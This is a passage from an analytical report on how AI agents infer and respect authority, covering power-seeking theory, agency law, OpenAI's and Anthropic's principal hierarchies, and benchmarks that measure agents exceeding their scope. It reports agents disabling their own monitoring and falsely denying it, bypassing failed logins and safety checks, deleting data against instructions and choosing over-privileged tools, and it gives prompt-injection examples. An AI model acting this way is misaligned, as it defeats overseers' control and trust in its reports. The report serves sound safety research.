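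Corrigibility requires more than staying within a permission boundary. An agent can obey every access rule while persuading its owner that nobody should ever revoke its access. An enforcement point checks the agent's actions against those rules, so it would not flag a persuasive message.

### Why agents may keep access they don't need

The delegation model assumed that the agent wants more than its principal would choose. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) gives a reason to expect this. It studies Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent moves between states and collects rewards. In many of these worlds, the best strategy for most possible reward functions is to keep options open and avoid being switched off.

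Suppose an agent can either give up its write access, which leaves only one possible outcome, or keep it and later choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is assigned a random reward between 0 and 1, the best outcome is among the three with probability ¾, so an optimal agent keeps its access in three-quarters of cases. No reward is given for access itself. The agent keeps it because it is useful for most of the goals the agent might have.

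The tendency to seek power doesn't always hold, even for optimal agents. Turner and colleagues measure power roughly as the reward an agent could expect to obtain from a state, averaged over possible reward functions. They construct cases in which one move leads to more power than another but is no more likely to be optimal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that can be pointed at different goals. But developers choose only a few of the possible reward functions, and they can penalise an agent for holding access it doesn't use. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also applies its prediction to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise their training reward.

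The theory therefore supports treating b as positive but does not indicate its size. It also suggests that an agent allowed to narrow its own permissions may have reason to do so less often than its principal would like, even though giving up access is safe in the sense of the subset argument. An owner who wants the agent to drop access before it reads untrusted text should either have the system remove the access or check that the agent has dropped it.

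### An agent's judgement of its own limits

An agent would need to know its own bias to set its own cap. Suppose the owner in the delegation model asks the agent for b, to set the cap at 1 − b. An agent that knows it wants more than the task needs will answer zero, because free choice gives it what it wants. An agent with mistaken values may sincerely answer zero, because it believes the task needs θ + b. Either answer sets the cap at 1, which doesn't restrict the agent, whether its real bias is 0.01 or 0.4.

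The off-switch game has the same circularity, because the error that makes an agent overrate its plan can also make it think it doesn't need a check. In one example, an action is good with probability 0.6, but the agent mistakenly puts the probability at 0.95. The agent could ask the judge who stops 13.6% of bad actions, but it acts without asking and expects to gain 8.5. The real expected value is −2, and doing nothing would have been worth 0. Carey's misspecified agents and Milli and colleagues' robots with missing features go wrong in a similar way.

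An agent's view of itself can still be useful despite this circularity. An agent that is wrong about some things may still know that it is ignorant of others, such as which branches its user meant. Milli and colleagues also give a way for a robot to notice some of its own errors. They prove that a robot that estimates preferences in a standard way should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If the robot calculates that it should disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. The robot can run this test without knowing the right values, but the test detects only one type of error, and the robot's designers have to build it in correctly.

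An owner can also give more weight to an agent's doubts about itself than to its assurances. If the agent reports that it doesn't trust itself with write access, the owner can remove that access, though the agent will then get less work done. A report that it is ready for more access adds little evidence, since an agent with a serious flaw might say the same.

People misjudge their own limits too, and an owner may set an agent's ceiling badly. An outside judge helps because it may not make the same errors as the agent, but a second AI model with similar training may share the flaw it is supposed to catch. The owner also needs evidence of how far the agent's aims differ from the owner's, and that evidence shouldn't come from the agent's own account. For example, the owner could compare the access the agent took on past tasks with the access those tasks required, although a strategic agent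 could restrain itself while it builds up a record.

Carey suggests aiming for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than that the agent's whole model of human values is right. A mechanism outside the model that enforces the agent's permissions fits that description, but it protects the owner from the agent's misjudgement of itself only if the agent had no part in deciding those limits.

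## Who can grant authority to an AI agent, and may it infer a grant?

If an agent doesn't help set its own limits, its authority has to come from someone else. But people seldom state everything they authorise. A user who asks for a repair doesn't list the files the agent may open, so the agent has to infer part of the grant. Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem between people, and AI companies now publish their own rules for it.

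### Authority in agency law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to analyse AI agents and treats the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency as the most authoritative text on that law. The Restatement's definition of agency requires the agent's consent as well as the principal's control. An AI model probably can't consent in the legal sense, and the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. So although the rules of agency law don't bind AI agents, the law supplies principles for thinking about them.

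An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Suppose a bakery owner tells her manager to order supplies but spend no more than $500 at a time. The manager has actual authority to place a $400 order but not an $800 one.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with the agent. If the owner has told a flour supplier that the manager places her orders, and the supplier doesn't know about the $500 limit, the supplier can hold the owner to the $800 order. But the supplier's belief that the manager has authority must come from something the owner said or did, not just from the manager's own claim.

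An access token works rather like the owner's word to the supplier. GitHub accepts an agent's command to delete a branch because the agent uses the user's token, even if the user only asked for a list of branches. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a command's success as evidence that its principal wanted it.

Actual authority can be implied as well as stated. If a bakery owner asks her manager to run the bakery while she is away, he may order flour and call a plumber to fix a burst pipe, although she mentioned neither. The Restatement extends authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. The manager may not sell the oven, even at a good price, because that isn't incidental to running the bakery. Similarly, a user who asks a coding agent to fix a memory leak implies that it may read the relevant code and run the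 tests, but not that it may post the code on a public site to get advice.

What counts as incidental depends largely on custom, and most people know roughly what running a bakery involves. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user gives a goal but says almost nothing about the means, including whether the agent may use any platform, must report back, or may hand work to other agents. There is also no usual way of doing the job, so almost any profitable act could pass as incidental to it. Although implied authority gives clear answers for familiar tasks, it gives poor ones for the open-ended tasks that people increasingly give to agents.

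### Two published hierarchies

An AI agent can also have several principals at once, and they may disagree. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document, used in training, that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. The constitution recognises Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build products on Claude) and users as principals.

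Anthropic sets the outer limits on what Claude may do. Within them, operators can restrict or expand Claude's default behaviour, and can restrict users' permissions or extend them up to the operator's own level. Users can adjust whatever the operator leaves open. "Permissions" here means what Claude should agree to do, which may differ from what its credentials let it do. Anthropic wants Claude to scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

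OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It gives every instruction a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI calls this the chain of command.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Root |
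| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model, and some defaults in the Spec | Any level above |
| User | The person using the application, and some defaults in the Spec | Any level above; for the defaults, also an explicit instruction from a user or developer |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Any level above, including hints from context |
| No authority | The model's own messages, tool results and quoted text | Not applicable |

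The last row has the same effect as the rule about the bakery manager. A model can write "I have permission to delete these files" in its notes, but neither writing the sentence nor rereading it later gives the model permission. OpenAI also tells the model not to let its own earlier messages affect how it interprets higher-level principles.

The person talking to an agent can't always expand its authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer authorises a sales agent to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The agent should refuse, because the user has authority over some things, such as which cars to discuss, but not over the developer's prices.

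A principal can give authority to text that has none of its own by telling an agent to follow it. OpenAI describes a user who asks an agent to follow the security procedures on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator access to outside accounts. A reasonable agent would doubt that the user's request covered instructions no IT department would normally give, and OpenAI wants it to stop and ask. This works only if the agent notices that something is wrong, which is harder when a subtler attacker writes more ordinary instructions.

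### Agreeing a scope in advance

An agent has less to infer if it and the user agree on the scope before work starts. The October 2025 Model Spec required this for agents with complex tasks. The scope had to state which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when the agent had to stop for approval. It also had to set a time when the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

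In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London, giving the dates, the departure airport, the part of the city and the account to use. The agent replies with a plan that adds non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, none of which the user mentioned, and asks whether the plan is right. The agent proposed these limits, but they give it no authority until the user agrees. If it had assumed the budget and started booking without asking, it would have granted itself the authority to spend up to $4,000.

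A product's design can also determine the scope of an agent's authority. If a user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically and then asks the agent to fix a memory leak, the agent can edit the file without asking for approval.

Once the scope was settled, OpenAI required the agent to keep to it, even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's interest. The agent could only report the problem and ask for a wider scope. Some activities, including acquiring resources and creating sub-agents, needed explicit authorisation. OpenAI therefore left less to inference than agency law, under which a human agent can sometimes treat an unmentioned purchase as incidental to the job. But OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may start approving everything.

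### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

The order of authority stayed the same. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and also found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

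OpenAI has moved the principle on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. The 2025 version required the model to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and its examples included deleting files and "expanding permissions to systems or data". Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports that, according to the AI model Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. An agent still shouldn't infer a waiver from a user's impatience, because only guidelines can be overridden by hints from context.

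OpenAI kept a related rule at root level. Unless someone explicitly tells the model otherwise, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent could reason that the usual limits didn't apply because it was probably in a test.

In the new version, OpenAI also wants a model to consider what a user might decide after more thought, and to raise points the user may have missed. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of that decision as the user's actual decision. If an agent is 95% sure that its user would approve write access to a second repository, it has good reason to ask for the access and perhaps to recommend it, but the user hasn't granted it yet.

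Another addition to OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. A new section on human oversight requires models to stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

These statements describe what OpenAI wants. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Mowshowitz adds that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with hard cases.

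### When one agent instructs another

A chain of command works only if the model can tell who sent each message. Under OpenAI's scheme, the application labels each message as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or another source, and the model can't change the label. But the user label is also a catch-all for data that the application gives the model, so it doesn't prove that a person wrote the message.

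The problem becomes serious when one agent hands work to another. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the sub-agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. The instruction therefore gains a user's authority, although in the first agent's conversation it was only the model's own output and had none.

Suppose a user asks a coordinating agent to clean up old branches. The coordinator decides this means 14 branches on the shared server and tells a sub-agent to delete them, listing each by name. The user's request was vague, but the sub-agent receives an exact order, so it has no reason to ask what "old" means and will find no mismatch if it checks its actions against its instructions.

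Under agency law, the coordinator's order would not be enough, because agents can't pass on authority they don't have. Credentials that can only be narrowed at each handover enforce a similar rule, but they don't help here because the coordinator may hold a valid permission to delete branches and be free to pass it on. The user's original request would show that deleting those 14 branches was the coordinator's idea, but the sub-agent doesn't have that request.

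In 2025, OpenAI told agents to make sure that their sub-agents, at every level, worked under the same scope and obeyed any order to stop. This rule relies on the first agent, which may have misread the request. A sub-agent can't check an instruction against a scope it has never seen. OpenAI also proposed recording scopes in structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time. If the surrounding system gave the sub-agent that record and the user's own words, the sub-agent could check the instruction itself.

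Anthropic instead has a reviewing model check the task when the first agent hands it to a sub-agent, while it is still clear that the first agent chose it. A second check follows when the sub-agent finishes, in case something it read while working redirected it.

If a coordinator tells a sub-agent that the user has approved a deletion, the sub-agent has only a report of an approval. The coordinator may have misunderstood, or an attacker may have planted the claim in something the coordinator read. If the deletion can't be undone, the sub-agent should look for the approval in a record that the coordinator can't write to.

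### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents inferred far too much authority. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents were doing routine technical work. One treated an earlier instruction, given for a different purpose, as a reason to suppress safety alerts. The other removed a monitor from a program it was moving, to make the result match an existing version, and then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

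OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents persisted too hard at their tasks and escaping monitoring was not their goal. The models may instead have a tendency to evade monitoring, and OpenAI is developing tests for that. It says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

Over-persistence fits the way each agent connected the change to something it had been told to do. It fits the false denial less well, though a model can also misreport its work by mistake. Two cases are too few to decide between the explanations. Which one is right matters for prevention, because clearer instructions might help an over-persistent agent, while one trying to avoid monitoring would look for another excuse.

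Neither explanation gives the agents authority for what they did. According to ABC News, both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken it. They had noticed that the instructions might not permit this, but assumed they did when they could have asked.

The users may not have been able to authorise the change anyway. Safety monitoring protects the whole company, so an employee who wants a program repaired presumably can't waive it. An agent that infers a grant has to consider whether the person had the power to make it, as well as whether they meant to.

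The denial caused separate harm. In agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act (approve it afterwards), but generally has to know the important facts. A user who believes the monitor is still in place cannot approve its removal or have it restored.

### Where inference ends

Agents can't avoid inference altogether. A user who asks for a bug fix doesn't want to choose every variable name. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated. A reasonable inference fills in a detail of something the principal asked for. An agent begins to grant itself permission when it argues from the principal's goal that a limit doesn't apply.

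An agent can't infer authority from the user's goal alone, because the goal supports any action that would help achieve it. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching for other credentials. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. Both agents were probably right that their users wanted the work finished. But someone had set up the login and the check, and being blocked by either is evidence of what that person wanted. The block may be a mistake, in which case the agent can report it.

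Inferring a permission is also riskier than inferring an action. If an agent wrongly infers that its user wants a file renamed, the result is one misnamed file. If it wrongly infers that the user wants it to have write access to a repository, every later change it makes there relies on a permission the user didn't intend to give, including any change an attacker persuades it to make. An agent can reasonably infer which access to request, but it shouldn't treat that inference as a grant.

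For ordinary actions, OpenAI gave a usable test in 2025: an agent that is still unsure what the user wants may make reasonable assumptions, provided the result would be acceptable under every plausible reading and carries no significant risk that the user hasn't approved. Anthropic's reviewing model applies a stricter standard, under which anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. This standard would be unworkable if it applied to every small choice, but Anthropic lets file reading and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review.

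Even a strict standard is hard to apply. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had wrongly allowed, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but interpreted the user's real consent too broadly. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user having approved a similar action once before. Under agency law, a principal's repeated acceptance of similar acts can imply authority for the next one, but a single approval is weak evidence of such authority.

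Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches." The user has clearly authorised some tidying, so the agent can list the branches and check which have been merged into the main code. But "old" could mean merged, untouched for six months or abandoned, and the user didn't mention the shared server. Most readings of the request allow the agent to delete merged branches from the user's own machine, and the work survives in the main code. Only some allow it to delete unmerged branches from the shared server, which could destroy a colleague's work, so the agent should show the user the list and ask about those first. The agent's pattern for picking out old branches may be a sensible guess, but the user didn't choose it, so a match doesn't show that the user wanted the branch deleted.

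A user who says "Cancel my job" has named the action but not the job, meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. In the incident Anthropic recorded, the agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. But a similar name is poor evidence of ownership, and the user asked to cancel only their own job. If the system's records show that the user has exactly one job running, the agent can cancel it without asking, because the request can't plausibly mean any other job. If the user has three, the agent should ask which one, even though the wait may waste some computing time.

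Anthropic's reviewer might block the cancellation even when the user has only one job, because it doesn't receive tool results and can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. An agent may therefore have to ask even when it is right about what its user authorised, if the reviewer can't see the evidence.

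## Do current agents stay within the scope they were given?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to treat authority. In 2026, several research groups measured how agents treat it in practice. Most gave agents ordinary tasks where an unauthorised action was possible and recorded how often the agents took it.

### How AuthorizationBench works

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, one of the broadest of these tests, from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond a person's instructions. The cases came from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into an "authorization contract" containing the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the scope. The agent sees only the instruction.

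In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. A test that measured only ability would have counted this run as a success.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the harm that overstepping would cause, or the pressure on the agent, one at a time. They defined 14 kinds of pressure, such as a vague instruction, an old instruction that may no longer apply, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. Two of the 14, including planted commands, are malicious.

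The agents worked in a simulated environment with mock services. No access control blocked the out-of-scope actions, and an agent could always finish the task without them. Agents could also message the user, played by another AI model, which replied only when contacted and refused any out-of-scope action the agent proposed.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop and connects the model to its tools). Each of these 24 configurations attempted every task once, making 6,864 runs. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97.

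### How often agents overstep

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. The tasks come from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and each includes a pressure that could make an agent go wrong again. But the judge looked only for the listed actions, so it missed any other way of overstepping. The 19.2% figure is therefore more useful for comparing agents and conditions than for predicting what will happen in an ordinary office.

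Much of the risk seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If each run had an independent 19% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. An agent that oversteps on a task is therefore likely to do so again on the same task.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents on tasks closer to everyday work. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an agent continue each one for up to three more exchanges, with an AI model playing the user and the tools. The three models they tested averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean the agent went further beyond its instructions. About seven in ten continuations got the lowest score.

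Agents overstepped much more often in some situations than in others, which the averages don't show. In one situation, the agent's credential fails when it tries to upload code, and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in only 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model. In another, the agent needs to edit a read-only file, and in the third, the user asks only "how" and "why" questions. Across all three situations, models overstepped in the expected way at rates from 1% to 94%.

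Each model also had a different weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's credential most often, GPT-5.6 Terra got around the file protection most often, and Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat a question as an instruction. An owner who chose a model for its good record in one of these situations could end up with the worst one for another.

### What makes overstepping more likely

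A capable agent doesn't necessarily stay in scope. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 19.1% of runs where they completed the task and 19.7% of runs where they didn't. Across the 24 configurations, completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but overstepped more than any other model.

More reasoning barely changed how often agents overstepped overall, from 19.3% of runs at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

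Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not doing so would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or lost money. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The type of pressure mattered more. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped their scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection, possibly because developers have trained models to distrust planted commands, while an inconvenient procedure or a vague request doesn't look like an attack. The lower rate doesn't show that attackers are less dangerous, because the injections in these tasks were fixed in advance and real attackers adapt theirs. But defending only against injection doesn't address overstepping under ordinary pressure.

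### Does asking first help?

Agents consulted the simulated user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest.

The link between asking and overstepping less is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent that asks may already be taking more care and might have overstepped less often anyway. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, and the association remained, but they didn't adjust for differences between tasks within a domain. If vague tasks lead to both more questions and more overstepping, asking could help more than the figures suggest. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to make agents ask in randomly chosen runs and not in others.

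The 14.0% also includes runs in which the agent overstepped first and asked later. Of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, 214 had no question until after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. The same counts imply that when an agent asked before any overstep, it later overstepped in only about 5% of runs (99 of 2,034). The 5% figure makes asking look more effective than it is, because it excludes runs in which the agent overstepped with its first action and so had no chance to ask beforehand.

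The simulated user was also always available, had precise goals and never approved anything out of fatigue, whereas real users may be asleep, change their minds or be swayed by how the agent describes its plan. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the results don't show whether an agent would still ask sensible questions after several hours of work.

### Writing the scope down

If agents often misjudge an unstated scope, an obvious remedy is to state it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs across four coding agents and six models. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

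Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one stated what the user consented to. Removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% when it ran GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the statement, the agent had to infer the boundary from the request and the files instead of reading it in the prompt.

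The size of this effect is uncertain because Qu and colleagues picked those scenarios by hand. When they also varied features such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Results from the small set were also unstable. For a third model, the rate without the statement was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

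An explicit ban can work better. Lim and Neo added a rule against bypassing file protections to the project's instruction file. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing the protections entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. A written rule may therefore be enough for only some models, so an owner has to test each one.

Qu and colleagues also found that the harness, the software that runs the model, mattered more than the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue. AuthorizationBench doesn't show the same gap, with agents overstepping in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands and 19.6% in Anthropic's harness. It let agents message the user in every harness, which may explain part of the difference. Qu and colleagues also excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, and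 in a checked sample, about a quarter of the oversteps their automatic judge flagged were false alarms. Their results support having agents stop and ask, but the gap between 27.7% and 1.1% probably overstates the benefit.

### A limit the agent lost

A written limit helps only while the agent can still read it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and, as Tom's Hardware reported, told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails.

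Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software condenses the earlier text, a process called context compaction. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut it down there. Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted, and the compaction explanation is Yue's own.

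If she is right, her limit had disappeared from the text the agent was working from, so the agent did not knowingly ignore it. Better judgement about what users want might have made it pause before a mass deletion, but couldn't have restored the instruction. A credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have blocked the deletion whether or not the instruction was still in that text. The software could also keep such limits outside the conversation and reinsert them after every compaction.

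Yue's original instruction and her later messages telling the agent to stop both relied on the agent to act on them, whereas shutting down the program did not.

### Choosing more power than a task needs

An agent can do only what its user asked and still use far more authority than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are narrow, and the other three have broader access, affect more records or bypass safeguards. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company database.

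In Yang and colleagues' test, the first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. They counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

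Failures made the models more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A temporary error isn't evidence that an agent needs more authority, but the models often reacted as though it were.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found that the original measure misses many cases. It doesn't count cases where a model tries each narrow tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying a narrow tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18.0% of tasks by the original measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

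They also tried two inexpensive remedies. One was to label each tool with its level of privilege. The other was to instruct the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before escalating. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most in finishing tasks without a powerful tool:

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
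|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly changed the order in which the model tried its tools. It tried the narrow ones first, then used a powerful one anyway. The instruction had a larger effect, but it nearly gave away the answer, because retrying always works in this benchmark. The labels also separated narrow tools from powerful ones in every task, which is an ideal case.

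Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed just 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once and then reported that they had all failed. An owner worried about excess authority might welcome that, although the work would remain undone. With the instruction, the model completed 32.0% of tasks and used powerful tools even less often.

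General safety training doesn't reliably teach models to prefer narrow tools. When Yang and colleagues trained one small model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing between two harmless-looking ways to complete a legitimate one.

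Training models directly on tool choice worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of good tool choices, then rewarded them for finishing with narrow tools and penalised them for escalating too early. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The training tasks were new but followed the same design as the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools that fail in less predictable ways.

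### Respecting a line and drawing one

AuthorizationBench and the tests of coding agents measure whether an agent stays within limits that someone else set. An agent that sets its own limits needs the same ability, because both tasks depend on working out what the principal authorised. An agent that reads "why is this slow?" as a request to change the code will probably also think it needs permission to change the code when setting its own limits.

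But an agent could stay within the permissions it is given and still choose bad ones for itself. To choose well, it has to predict what access the task will require, express that as an exact rule, and consider what an attacker could do with the access if the agent were later misled. AuthorizationBench doesn't test these skills, because its agents start with all the access they need. Suppose a coding assistant never opens a private repository unless its task requires it. If it could choose its own access token, it might still pick one that covers every repository, as people who write rules in advance often do. Anyone who managed to redirect the assistant could then use it to reach every repository, even if it had a perfect score for staying in scope.

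ToolPrivBench comes closer to testing how an agent would draw a boundary, because its agents decide how much authority to use. But they choose from six ready-made tools, which is easier than specifying permissions from scratch. The models most often chose tools with more authority than they needed just after something had failed. That is a bad sign for letting agents widen their own access, because an agent is most likely to seek wider permissions after a failure.

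## Can an agent write or widen its own permissions under a limit set by others?

Choosing the narrowest of six ready-made tools is easier than writing an exact rule for a task nobody has seen before, but several designs have an AI model write the rule. Their designers have to decide what the model may read before it writes, who can correct the rule later, and which limits the model can't change.

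### Drafting a policy from the request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the details of the call. For example, a rule might let an agent send up to $100 at a time, and only to one account. Rules that forbid calls take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. In one test on hospital records, a rule blocked a command to delete the database, and the agent rewrote its code and finished the task correctly.

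Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft them. The model is given the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then removes the tools the request doesn't need and restricts how the agent may use the rest. It does this before it receives any email, web page or file, so a stranger can influence the draft only through text the user pasted into the request.

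CaMeL fixes the whole plan at this point, while Progent fixes only the permissions and the agent still chooses its steps one at a time.

The policy writer isn't fully independent of the agent. In the main tests, GPT-4o did both jobs, and the two copies differed only in their instructions and what they had read. This separation helps against planted text, but not against a flaw that both copies share.

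### Changing the policy during the task

The first draft of a policy can be too broad because the request leaves out a detail. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple, based on past transactions. The request doesn't include Apple's account number, so the first policy may have to allow transfers to any account. Once the agent has looked up the number, the policy can allow transfers only to that account.

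A first draft can also be too narrow. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent collects employees' hobbies from Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a company website. One employee has posted a link to a blog, and the agent needs permission to open it.

Progent therefore has the model decide after each tool call whether the policy might need updating, based on the call but not its result. If so, the model drafts a new policy using the result as well. An attacker may have written part of that result, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one before using it.

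The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once, because an agent that only gives up permissions can't exceed the ones it started with. Any other change is a widening and needs approval.

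Suppose the old policy allows payments of up to $100 to either of two accounts, and the new one removes one account and raises the limit on the other to $150. The solver would find a $120 payment that only the new policy allows, so Progent would request approval, even though a person might call the change a tightening.

The owner can set Progent to refuse all changes that widen permissions, approve them all, approve them for certain tools, or send them to a person. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

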